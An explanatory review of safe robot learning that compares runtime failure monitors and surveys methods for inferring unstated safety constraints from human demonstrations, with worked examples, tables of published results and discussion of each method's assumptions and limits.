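On average, the monitor intervened less than once per run. Some of the reporting is careless. The paper refers to a quarter of 50 runs, which is not a whole number, and gives the warning time before a failure as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 in another.

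Ahmed and Begum also compared several kinds of monitor on 480 recorded runs. The detection score in the table is the chance that a monitor rates a randomly chosen unsafe step as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Detection score | Successful corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five policies | 0.525 | 0% |
| Learned barrier function | 0.987 | 6.9% |
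| Current value of h only | 0.999 | not applicable |
| TAIL-Safe | 0.999 | 100% |

Disagreement between policies, a popular warning sign, was almost useless here because policies trained on the same demonstrations tended to agree on the same wrong action. The barrier function detected danger well but was nearly flat across the unsafe region, so it gave no direction for a correction. The current value of h was worse than Q at detecting runs that still looked fine but failed later. The corrections column is somewhat biased in favour of TAIL-Safe, because a correction counted as successful if the team's own reference version of Q rated the new action as safe.

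Ahmed and Begum describe a set of states from which the policy is "guaranteed to succeed" in the abstract on the conference's website. In the paper, they write "empirically succeeds" and state that the guarantees are empirical rather than formal. The guarantees hold if the objects stay within the range of the simulated runs (5 centimetres and 30 degrees), the lighting leaves them visible, and Q is accurate. They also depend on the digital twin, which predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality. The direction in which Q rises must also be a good substitute for knowing how the robot and the object will move.

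By the 3/n rule, 50 clean runs on the real robot support a failure rate of at most 6% per task. The 200 clean runs in simulation support a rate of at most 1.5%, but only in the simulator. A robot with a 6% failure rate that tried to pick up 1,000 objects a day would drop or miss about 60 of them.

Ahmed and Begum define safety for the monitor even more narrowly, as carrying out the task the way the policy learned it from the demonstrations. If the demonstrators had swung the arm too close to a colleague, a policy that did the same would still keep the object in view, receive familiar images and grasp well, so the monitor would let it continue.

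## Can an unstated rule be inferred from what people avoid doing?

People follow many rules that nobody has written down for a machine. A helper in a kitchen knows not to break the plates, and drivers slow down outside a school at closing time even without a sign. Recordings of this behavior don't label which actions break a rule, and the engineer may not know the rules either. The rules can still be inferred from the recordings, because people often give something up to follow them.

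Suppose people cross a room of nine square tiles, arranged three by three, from the middle tile on the left side to the middle tile on the right. Each step takes them to a neighbouring tile, diagonals included. The straight route over the centre tile is 2 tile widths long. The route around it, above or below, takes two diagonal steps and is 2.83 tile widths long. If ten people cross and all ten go around, each walks 0.83 tile widths further than necessary. If they wanted only a short walk, knew the room and could have gone straight, something must have kept them off the centre tile, such as wet paint.

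The recordings contain no evidence about whether the corner tiles have wet paint, because no short route crosses them and people would avoid them anyway.

Inverse reinforcement learning, the older technique, infers a person's reward from their behaviour. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes inverse constraint learning as a way to infer the constraint when the reward is taken as given.

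### Treating better routes as violations

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, apply this reasoning directly. If a demonstrator obeyed the rule and otherwise did as well as possible, any trajectory that would have scored better must break the rule. Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate better trajectories.** Starting from a demonstration, the program changes it in a random direction by a random amount, keeps the result if it scores better and is physically possible, and repeats from there.
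2. **Divide the space into cells.** Each cell z gets an unknown value O(z), which is 1 if the rule forbids the cell and 0 if not.
3. **Write down what the trajectories imply.** Over the cells that a demonstration crosses, the sum of O(z) is 0. Over the cells that a better-scoring trajectory crosses, it is at least 1.
4. **Test each cell.** The program assumes that a cell is safe and looks for values of O that fit everything else. If there are none, the cell must be unsafe.

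In the nine-tile room, the straight route crosses only one tile that the demonstrators did not use, so that tile must be the forbidden one. If the room is one column wider, the straight route crosses two such tiles, and a detour shows only that at least one of them is forbidden. If a demonstrator then walks from the top of the room to the bottom across one of the two, that tile is safe and the other must be forbidden. The program can also look for the unsafe point by changing only one point of a demonstration. If the changed trajectory scores better, the new point must be the unsafe one.

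Chou and colleagues measured how much the better-scoring trajectories contribute, using a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area. Before any demonstration, 2²⁵ (about 34 million) sets of forbidden cells are possible. The table shows how many remain.

| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the demonstrations | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Adding better-scoring trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

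More demonstrations cannot narrow the last three sets to one, because the sets differ on two cells and no task on this grid has a shorter route that passes through only one of those cells.

Chou and colleagues prove that their method can show a state to be unsafe only if it lies within one time step's travel of the edge of the forbidden area. A route that goes deeper has to cross that edge first, so the violation may have happened there. Under their conditions, the cells that the method marks as certainly unsafe really are unsafe, but in their experiments these cells often covered much less than the true forbidden area. A learner that avoids only these cells may therefore still break the rule.

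People are seldom perfectly efficient. When Chou and colleagues recorded human steering in a driving simulator, they counted a trajectory as certainly unsafe only if the quantity the driver was trying to minimize was less than 90% of its value on the driver's own trajectory. Between 90% and 100%, they assumed that the probability of a violation fell from 1 to 0. The map they inferred was the least accurate in their experiments.

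### Choosing the most likely rule

When several rules fit the recordings, one can ask which makes them least surprising. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people usually choose good routes and sometimes choose worse ones. The probability of a route τ with total reward R(τ) is

P(τ) = e^R(τ) / Z if τ obeys the rule, and 0 otherwise,

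where Z is the sum of e^R(τ) over all routes that obey it. Forbidding a route removes it from Z and makes every remaining route more likely.

Suppose the reward in the nine-tile room is minus the distance travelled, and only two steps are allowed. There are then three possible routes, one straight through the centre tile and two detours around it. With no rule, the straight route has a 53% probability and each detour has 23%. If the centre tile is forbidden, each detour has 50%. Ten recorded detours are therefore about 2,000 times as likely with the rule as without it.

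The program adds constraints one at a time. For each candidate, which may be a place, an action or a feature of the surroundings, it calculates what share of the expected routes would use it. It discards any candidate that appears in a demonstration, adds the one with the largest share, and recalculates. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and recorded routes. This method may not find the best set of constraints, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the set it finds accounts for at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size.

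The stopping rule matters because the rule that makes the recorded behaviour most likely is one that forbids everything nobody did. Suppose all ten people went round the top of the centre tile. Forbidding the bottom route as well makes their behaviour another 1,024 times as likely. That improvement is far above Scobee and Sastry's threshold, so the program would forbid the bottom route. This isn't unreasonable, since ten people choosing at random would all pick the same side only once in 512 times, but people who keep left out of habit would produce the same recordings without any such rule.

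Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a nine-by-nine grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which nobody heading for the goal would have done anyway. They also tested it on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor, one of the few tests in this field with real people. They derived the reward from earlier recordings of people crossing the same floor when it was empty. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle. It marked only some of the obstacle's cells, but enough to make routes through the rest unlikely. It also marked three cells that were free.

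### Learning the rule with a neural network

A program cannot list every candidate constraint for a robot whose state consists of a hundred continuous numbers. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace the list with a network ζ(s, a), which gives a value near 1 for a permitted step and near 0 for a forbidden one. Training alternates between two tasks:

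1. **Train a policy under the current rule.** The learner practises in a simulator to earn as much reward as it can while almost never taking steps that ζ forbids. A self-adjusting penalty enforces this.
2. **Update the rule.** The program compares the learner's steps with the demonstrators' and changes the network's weights in the direction

average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations − average of ∇ log ζ over the learner's runs,

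where ∇ log ζ is the change in the weights that would raise log ζ fastest. This makes the demonstrators' steps more permissible and the learner's less so.

At the start, ζ permits everything, so in the nine-tile room the learner walks straight across. Both the learner and the demonstrators use the entrance and exit tiles, so the two averages roughly cancel there. Only the learner uses the centre tile, so ζ falls there. In the next round, the learner walks around it, and once its routes match the demonstrators', the update is zero. An extra term pulls ζ towards 1 everywhere to keep the network from forbidding more than necessary.

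In one test, a learner was meant to drive laps of a track and earned points for each marked tile it drove onto. Without the inferred rule, it drove back and forth over one tile and outscored the expert. In two other tests, simulated robots earned reward for distance, and a hidden rule forbade them to go more than three units backwards, although moving backwards was easier. With the inferred rule, the learners matched the expert in all three tests. They did much worse when the rule came from a classifier trained once to tell the expert's runs from an unconstrained learner's.

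The learner finds out which actions are forbidden by trying them and having its behaviour compared with that of people who avoid them. This harms nobody in a simulator, but it would be unsafe on a real road. Anwar and colleagues point out that even a basic simulator is hard to build for some systems, such as industrial plants.

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) also assumes safe demonstrations and known rewards. Its learner estimates the value of each action from its reward and the apparent safety of the states involved, to balance excessive caution against high-reward trajectories that may contain unsafe steps.

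### Several tasks that share one rule

A natural remedy for the keep-left problem is to watch the same people do a different task. If that task takes them along the bottom row of the room, they cross the bottom tile and show that it is permitted. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) builds a method on this idea.

They describe the inference as a game. Let J(π, f) be the expected total of a quantity f over a run of policy π, and let π_E be the expert's policy. One player chooses a policy for the current constraint c:

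maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c).

The learner thus earns as much reward r as it can without being less safe than the expert by the standard of c. The other player chooses the constraint on which the learner looks worst compared with the expert:

maximise J(π, c) − J(π_E, c).

In practice, this second step compares the expert with all the learner's policies so far, so the constraint does not forget earlier violations. If there are K tasks with different rewards but a common rule, each task k has its own policy π_k and expert π_E,k, and the constraint player maximises the sum

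Σₖ [J(π_k, c) − J(π_E,k, c)].

A constraint that forbids something an expert did on any of the tasks now lowers the total.

For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that at least one of the constraints found during training leads to a policy with

J(π, c*) ≤ J(π_E, c*) + εT and J(π, r) ≥ J(π_E, r),

where c* is the true constraint, T is the horizon, and ε shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue. The learner is then about as safe as the expert and earns at least as much. The expert can be inefficient, and has to be safe only on average. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among those the program can represent, that the learner finds the best policy in each round, and that there are enough demonstrations to know the expert's averages exactly. Like any limit on expected cost, it allows unsafe runs.

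An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze shows the benefit of learning from more tasks. The robot can walk through the walls, but each step inside one carries a penalty that is hidden from the learner. The experiment has ten tasks with different goals. The network inferred nonexistent walls from one task's demonstrations, and these would have made more than half of the tasks impossible. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten also failed. When the network learned from all ten tasks together, it recovered the walls approximately, and the learner matched the experts in reward and violations.

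Recovering a rule exactly takes far more variety. Kim and colleagues prove that it is possible if there are as many different optimal experts as state-action pairs, and the rule limits what each expert can achieve. For nine tiles with eight moves each, that is 72 experts. With fewer tasks, drawn at random, they can still bound the average violation on new tasks of the same kind.

They also tried an adapted version of the method of Chou and colleagues on a robot with about 30 state variables and runs of more than 1,000 steps. Sampling whole trajectories evenly was impractical at this size, so they searched over policies instead. The true speed limit was 0.75, and the adapted method's estimate was off by about 0.25, compared with 0.006 for their own method after ten rounds.

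### Inferring a rule without breaking it

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) wanted a method that needs neither a simulator nor recordings of violations. Their method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions from optimisation, which describe what must be true at the best permitted choice.

Suppose a driver passing a loading bay would prefer 3 metres per second, so that the reward for speed a is −½(a − 3)², but the driver goes at 2. At 2 this reward still has an upward slope of 1, so going slightly faster would be better. A driver making the best permitted choice would speed up unless a limit prevented it. If the limit is L, the KKT conditions for this case are

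3 − a = λ, λ ≥ 0, λ(a − L) = 0.

If a driver goes at a = 2, the first condition gives λ = 1 and the last then requires L = 2, so one recording is enough to find the limit. If the driver goes at a = 3, λ = 0, which shows only that the limit is 3 or higher.

When an engineer knows the form of the rule and only a number is missing, very few demonstrations can be enough to infer it. Zhang and colleagues recovered a limit of −2.98 from one demonstration on a simulated running robot whose rule was not to go further back than −3. On another robot with the same rule they got −2.05, and they attribute the error to demonstrations that were further from optimal.

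If the form of the rule is unknown, a network has to represent it, and the KKT conditions aren't enough because they apply only at states that the demonstrators visited. The method, called CF-KKT, therefore adds imagined violations:

1. One network learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state.
2. A second network represents the constraint. Training penalises it if it forbids a demonstrated step or if the reward's slope at that step is left unexplained.
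3. The program takes a stretch of 24 demonstrated steps, changes the actions at random, and uses the first network to predict what would have happened. It does this 64 times.
4. It keeps the versions that would have earned more than the original, including an estimate of the reward still to come, and trains the constraint network to treat them as violations.

The reasoning is the same as for the straight route across the room. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator was optimal and the predictions are exact, an alternative that earns more reward must break the rule at some step. Neither condition holds exactly in practice. A prediction error can make a safe alternative look better than it is, and the program would then learn to forbid it. Training also raises the average constraint value over the whole stretch, although the proof shows only that some step in it breaks the rule.

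The researchers compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also uses recordings of behaviour that may break rules. In four simulated mazes, a planner used the map inferred by each method to steer to a goal. The figures are the share of time steps spent in the forbidden area.

| Maze | Planner with the true map | ICSDICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 17.4% | 4.2% |
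| Wide | 3.2% | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| Disk | 0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 20.9% | 9.3% |

Even with the true map, the controller committed some violations because it cut corners. CF-KKT's violation rate was much closer to that level than ICSDICE's, though results varied between training runs. In the obstacle maze, the standard deviation was 6.8 percentage points, which was larger than the average.

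On five tasks with simulated walking and running robots, CF-KKT had between 35% and 97% fewer violations than ICSDICE. It still committed violations in about 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the task. In these tests, the claim that no unsafe data is needed applies only to inferring the constraint. To train the robots' policies, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 steps from a data set that may contain violations, after removing those that the inferred constraint marked as unsafe.

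The method depends heavily on the reward. Replacing the true reward formula with a network trained to predict its values raised violations on one task from 15 to 89 steps in 1,000. The KKT conditions use the reward's slope, which the network can get wrong even when it predicts the reward well.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also infers constraints without examples of violations and notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations to be accurate.

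### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

An inferred rule can also go into a run-time filter that uses a control barrier function. If h(s) is the safety margin in state s, positive where the system is safe, the filter permits an action leading to state s′ only if

h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s) ≥ 0.

With α = 0.2, a margin of 1 may shrink to 0.8 in one step and to 0.64 in the next, but it never reaches zero. Engineers can derive h mathematically if they know which states count as failures. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) covers the case where they don't know this, with tailgating as an example.

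Yang and Sibai start with a controller that heads for the goal and ignores safety. This controller replaces the known reward as the model of what the demonstrators would have done without the rule. They train a network to distinguish the states the demonstrators visited from those the controller reaches while obeying the constraint learned so far. After several rounds, they use the network to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and train the barrier function on those labels. The table compares the resulting filter with one trained on true labels.

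| Simulated task | Collisions, inferred labels | Collisions, true labels | Goal reached, inferred labels | Goal reached, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and round obstacle | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car at fixed speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor near the ground | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The inferred labels worked nearly as well as the true ones on the first three tasks but much worse on the quadrotor. Retraining the barrier function in every round took longer but cut the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%. Two earlier methods, which do not use the controller to infer what the demonstrators were avoiding, collided in 66% and 75% of quadrotor runs. Yang and Sibai also found that performance depends strongly on the threshold above which a state counts as unsafe, which they chose separately for each task.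 A neural network barrier function has no proof of correctness, unlike one an engineer derives from a known model.

Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, use even less information: their demonstrations contain states but no actions, and the reward is unknown. They build on adversarial imitation, which Shao and colleagues also used, where a second network distinguishes the learner's steps from the expert's. They require that network to have the form of the barrier condition, h(s′) − h(s) + αh(s). Training pushes h above zero in the expert's states and below zero in the learner's.

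The program therefore assumes that everything the learner does is unsafe. This is useful early in training, when the learner often hits walls, but later many of the states it reaches are harmless. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be too cautious if the demonstrations show only a few of the safe ways to do the task.

Researchers trained a small robot car in simulation with randomly placed obstacles, then ran it in a real room with four obstacle layouts.

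| Method | Collisions | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with a policy network | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same with a barrier function | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Imitation with a planner | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The same with a barrier function | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

The barrier function clearly helped, but 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. The policy network with a barrier function avoided every obstacle but almost never reached the goal, so its runs are weak evidence of whether it had learned the rule. With the planner, the car avoided the obstacles and usually reached the goal.

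### What each method has to be given

The methods avoid the need for a stated rule or cost labels by assuming other things.

| Method | Known reward | Simulator or model | Unsafe trials in training | Demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Yes | Exact model | None, calculated from the model | Always obey, near-optimal |
| Scobee and Sastry | Yes | Exact model | None | Always obey, usually efficient |
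| Anwar and colleagues | Yes | Simulator | Yes, simulated | Always obey, usually efficient |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, for every task | Simulator | Yes, simulated | Safe on average |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes, including its slope | Learned from the demonstrations | None, imagined with the learned model | Always obey, locally optimal |
| Yang and Sibai | No, a goal-seeking controller instead | Exact model | Yes, simulated | Safe, otherwise act like the controller |
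| Vishwakarma and colleagues | No | Simulator | Yes, simulated | Assumed safe |

The method of Zhang and colleagues is the closest fit for an archive of ordinary driving, which comes with no simulator of the same roads. But it still needs a formula for what the drivers wanted. In a maze, that is the distance to the goal. Real drivers also care about comfort, fuel, scenery and familiar streets, and the method will wrongly infer a rule from any preference missing from the formula. For example, if enough people take the coast road for the view, it will infer that the motorway is forbidden. Another kind of method avoids this problem by permitting only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, so it doesn't need a formula for what people wanted.

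## How reliable is an inferred rule, and what if the demonstrators broke it?

An engineer who infers a rule from recordings will want to use it for other trips and perhaps on other vehicles. Whether that is safe depends on what the inference found and whether the people in the recordings obeyed the rule.

### What safe demonstrations reveal

Careful drivers pass a fallen tree without touching it. They also never approach within 20 metres of it at 20 m/s, because at that speed and distance they would hit it. Someone who sees only recordings of their driving cannot tell whether they were avoiding the tree itself or every state from which they could no longer miss it.

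Qadri and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A policy that never enters the failure set also never enters the unavoidable-failure set, because it would then end up in the failure set. The converse holds because the failure set is part of the unavoidable-failure set. Both rules therefore permit the same policies and have the same best policy, so safe demonstrations cannot distinguish between them.

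The inference returns the larger set. Suppose the expert and an unconstrained learner both vary their behaviour, preferring runs with more reward but sometimes taking any run open to them. A network trained to tell the learner's states from the expert's then converges to

c(s) = log(ρ_L(s)/ρ_E(s)),

where ρ_L(s) and ρ_E(s) measure how often the learner and the expert visit state s. The learner visits every state now and then. The expert visits all of them except those in the unavoidable-failure set, where ρ_E is zero and c is infinite. The proof needs an expert who eventually visits every safe state. Real drivers visit only a few, and the same formula would also forbid safe states that they had no reason to visit. Recordings of many different tasks reduce this error because together they cover more states.

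Qadri and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated car that had to get past a round obstacle, using about 200 pairs of start and goal positions. One version of the car could change its speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. They numerically calculated each version's unavoidable-failure set and compared it with the constraint that Kim and colleagues' multi-task method learned. The two were similar for both versions. For the more agile car, the unavoidable-failure set was hardly larger than the obstacle. Many experiments in this field use agile robots, which may be why researchers had assumed that the inference recovers the failure set.

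The larger set is more useful for a run-time filter on the same vehicle, because the filter has to act before failure becomes unavoidable. But a rule learned from one vehicle may not suit another. At distance d from the tree, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must keep its speed v low enough that v² ≤ 16d, while a lorry that brakes at 4 m/s² must keep v² ≤ 8d. A rule learned from lorries would forbid the car to be within 50 metres of the tree at 20 m/s, although it can stop in 25. The car would be safe but slower than necessary. If a task started the car 40 metres from the tree at that speed, no policy could obey the rule.

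Qadri and colleagues' own reasoning suggests that moving a rule from a moderately agile vehicle to a clumsier one should not cause excessive caution, although they also expect it in this case. A lorry that can still miss the tree can stay outside its own unavoidable-failure set. That set contains the car's, so the lorry then obeys the car's rule without any extra restriction. Whether the rule is dangerous for the lorry depends on how the engineer enforces it. A planner that looks far enough ahead and models the lorry's brakes will slow the lorry in time. A filter that checks only the next state would make the lorry brake too late, as a filter designed for dry tarmac does on a wet road.

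Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint for each of several different vehicles and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. If the vehicles differ only in their brakes, however, the result is the set of states forbidden for the vehicle with the best brakes.

### Why behaviour at a limit hides what people want

Most methods that produce such constraints start from a known reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the reverse problem of inferring the reward when the constraints are known. If the speed limit is 50 km/h and drivers obey it, someone who would like to drive at 55 and someone who would like to drive at 90 both drive at 50. Their driving shows that they want to go at least that fast, but not how much faster.

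If no constraint is binding and the expert varies their behaviour in the standard way, an observer can recover the reward up to changes that never affect which policy is best, such as giving part of a reward one step earlier. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when a constraint is binding, one can also add any positive multiple of the constrained quantity to the reward without changing the expert's behaviour, even though this rewards breaking the rule. In their example, an expert may choose one of two actions at most 75% of the time. The expert reaches that limit whenever the action's reward advantage is about 1.1 or more, so an observer cannot tell an advantage of 2 from one of 100.

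This matters when conditions change. If the limit rises to 100 km/h, the two drivers will behave differently, and a reward inferred at the old limit cannot predict how. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that an inferred reward works for every other limit and for slightly different dynamics only if it differs from the true reward by no more than a constant. If the reward may take any form, the recordings never determine it that closely. They can if the engineer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features and those features pass a test the engineer can run in advance.

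### Permitting only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that infers shared limits without knowing the reward. It learns from demonstrators who have different, unknown goals but all stay within the same unknown limits. CoCoRL describes each demonstrator by the average total of certain features per run, such as seconds above the speed limit and seconds too close to the car in front. Each cost must be a weighted sum of these features, but the weights can be unknown.

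Suppose driver A averages 4 seconds of speeding per trip and never follows too closely, while driver B never speeds but averages 6 seconds of close following. A policy that tosses a coin before each trip and then drives like A or like B will average 2 seconds of speeding and 3 of close following. Its cost is the same mixture of their costs. If A's policy π₁ and B's policy π₂ both stay within the limit κ, then for any share λ of trips driven like A,

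J(mixture) = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂) ≤ λκ + (1 − λ)κ = κ.

If all the demonstrators stayed within every limit, even inefficiently, then so does any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of theirs, however it produces those totals. These averages form the convex hull of the demonstrations, which for three drivers and two features is a triangle. Each side of the triangle becomes a linear limit on the features, and an ordinary constrained learner can then maximise any new reward within those limits.

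CoCoRL permits no policy outside the hull. A policy that neither speeds nor follows closely has totals of 0 and 0, which no mixture of A and B produces, so CoCoRL does not permit it. Nobody has specified that less speeding is safer, and one of the unknown limits might require a minimum speed. Lindner and colleagues prove that no method could safely permit more without further assumptions, because for every policy outside the hull, there is a set of limits that all the demonstrators obeyed and that the policy breaks. Adding a third driver who does neither would make the hull a triangle that includes this policy. If the demonstrators are also the best possible for their various goals, and the goals are varied enough, the hull eventually includes the best safe policy for new goals of the same kind.

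An inferred rule's reliability depends heavily on the features. If the only feature is the car's sideways position as it passes the tree, and half the drivers pass 2 metres to the left and half 2 metres to the right, their average position is at the tree. The theorem doesn't apply here, because the number of collisions is not a weighted sum of positions. The engineer would have to include a feature that counts collisions.

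The guarantee also covers only expected cost, so a single trip can still involve much more speeding or close following than the average.

In practice, an engineer has to estimate each driver's averages from a finite number of trips. Let there be k demonstrators, n limits and m features, with a discount of γ. Lindner and colleagues' theorem states that if each demonstrator supplies more than

m · log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ))

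runs, the chance that a policy in the estimated hull exceeds any limit by more than ε is below δ. The published proof leaves out a square. It uses McDiarmid's inequality, which needs the square of the range of a run's total cost, and that range is 1/(1 − γ). The corrected number of runs is

log(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²).

With 10 features, 3 limits, 200 demonstrators, a δ of 5% and an ε of one tenth of the highest possible cost, this comes to 470 runs from each demonstrator. The published formula gives the same number for γ = 0.9 but only 47 for γ = 0.99. The theorem also assumes that each demonstrator follows one fixed policy in every run, so an archive with one or two trips per driver is not enough.

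Lindner and colleagues prove that a seemingly simpler method, inferring a reward from the safe demonstrations and maximising it, can produce unsafe policies. Their counterexample has two actions, each allowed at most half the time. A haulage firm would face the same problem if it had two streets to choose from and neither could carry more than half of its lorries. The only safe policy is an even split. Any reward that makes an even split optimal must value both streets equally, so sending every lorry down the same street is also optimal, even though it is unsafe.

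A shared penalty for unsafe behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. If one customer is indifferent between the streets and another gains 1 from the second street, no single penalty can make both indifferent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that if the learner also earns a suitable bonus for randomness, some penalty reproduces the constrained behaviour exactly. But the right penalty depends on the reward and the limit, so a penalty that suits one task may be wrong for another.

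Lindner and colleagues tested CoCoRL at a simulated four-way junction. The demonstrators were programs that preferred different speeds and directions but shared limits on things such as speeding, distance to other cars and crashes. Whenever the learner found a policy inside the hull, that policy respected the true limits, even when the demonstrators had only turned left or right and the learner had to go straight on, or when aggressive traffic replaced the defensive traffic of the demonstrations. Learners that used inferred rewards usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances where these conflicted with the reward.

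CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. When the search found no policy inside the hull, the program switched to a controller that waits in front of the junction, which is safe but earns no reward.

These limits transfer better than a set of forbidden states because they apply to what happens on a trip, such as seconds of speeding. A lorry with the same totals as a car is therefore treated the same way. In a grid test, Lindner and colleagues changed how actions worked. The demonstrators' own policies became unsafe when reused, while CoCoRL's stayed within the limits.

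### When a demonstrator breaks the rule

Suppose the limit on average cost is 1.0 and three drivers have average costs of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6. The third driver breaks the rule, but CoCoRL treats all three as safe and so permits any average cost between 0.4 and 1.6. It would wrongly certify an equal mix of the last two drivers, which has an average cost of 1.2. If riskier driving earns more reward, the learner will choose driving with an average cost of 1.6.

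Adding careful drivers does not help, because adding points to a convex hull never shrinks it. If 1% of drivers exceed the limit, a group of 200 demonstrators has an 87% chance of including at least one who does. Lindner and colleagues name unsafe demonstrations as a main limitation of their method.

Methods that look for the most likely rule have a different problem, which is that a single violation can rule out the true rule if it is treated as a hard constraint. In the nine-tile room with wet paint on the centre tile, ten people go around and an eleventh walks straight across. Under a hard constraint, the eleventh route has a probability of zero, so the probability of all eleven routes together, which is the product of their individual probabilities, is also zero. Scobee and Sastry's program would drop the centre tile from its list of candidates before calculating anything.

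One could instead assume that each person has a 5% chance of ignoring the rule. The eleven routes are then about 79 times as likely with the rule as without it, so the inference succeeds. But if three people cross the paint and ten go around, the routes are about five times as likely without the rule. The engineer also cannot get the 5% from the recordings and has to assume it. If the engineer had chosen 0.01%, a single person crossing the paint would have made "no rule" the better explanation.

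Most published methods assume that demonstrators never break the rule. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* lists an infallible expert among the field's common assumptions, and the method that Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026 still needs demonstrators who always obey the rule.

### Limits that hold only on average

In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) infer a constraint that limits average cost, so individual demonstrations may exceed the limit. The reward is known, and training alternates between improving the learner's policy and adjusting the constraint, much as in the game of Kim and colleagues. Each new constraint must keep the demonstrations' average cost within a fixed limit.

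The three drivers above have an average cost of 0.93, so the true rule, with its limit of 1.0, still fits the recordings. If the third driver's cost were 2.1 instead of 1.6, the average would be 1.1 and the true rule would no longer fit. The method therefore tolerates some rule-breakers if enough other people are well within the limit. It cannot correct a habit that most people share, such as rolling through a stop sign. Gaurav and colleagues expect that with imperfect demonstrators the method would find some other constraint that makes the demonstrated behaviour optimal.

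An idealised version of the method provably ends up reproducing the expert, provided that no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's. The version tested simplifies a step and loses this guarantee. In all four small test tasks, it recovered known constraints more accurately than the earlier neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. On one grid, for example, its mean squared error was 0.04, compared with 0.21 for the earlier method.

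Gaurav and colleagues also used recordings of real traffic on German motorways, where nobody knows the true constraint. They counted their method as successful because it forbade fewer of the recorded speeds and gaps than the methods they compared it with, reasoning that states the experts visited should be acceptable. By this measure, a method that learned to forbid tailgating would score worse if some of the recorded drivers had tailgated.

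A later study, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024), did include violations. Papadimitriou and Brown gave Gaurav and colleagues' method 200 demonstrations labelled as good, some of which broke the rule. The demonstrators were simulated running robots that earned reward for moving forward, with a hidden penalty beyond position 8 for one robot and position 10 for the other. The inferred limits were off by about 8 and 10 units, which put them so close to the starting positions that a learner obeying them would hardly move. It is unclear whether the violations caused these errors, because Papadimitriou and Brown report no run on clean demonstrations for comparison.

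### Confidence levels and caution near the data

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* introduces CA-ICRL. The engineer chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and the method aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For each run, it estimates the share of people who would judge the run safe and models the uncertainty in this share with a beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown proportion. It then uses a cautious value from the low end of the distribution.

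For example, suppose comparisons with the demonstrations have given the equivalent of two votes that a run is safe and none that it is unsafe. We can then be 90% confident that the true share exceeds 0.46. After eight such votes, that bound rises to 0.77. The constraint therefore starts strict and relaxes as demonstrations accumulate. If the resulting policy earns too little reward, the engineer knows to collect more demonstrations.

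In tests on five simulated robots, a confidence level of 70% led to violations in fewer than 30% of runs for every robot except one that balances a pole. Raising the level reduced both violations and reward. The violation rates fit the confidence level partly by coincidence, because the level concerns only whether the inferred constraint is strict enough. A learner can still commit many violations if it obeys a strict enough constraint poorly, and it can commit few even when the constraint is too loose.

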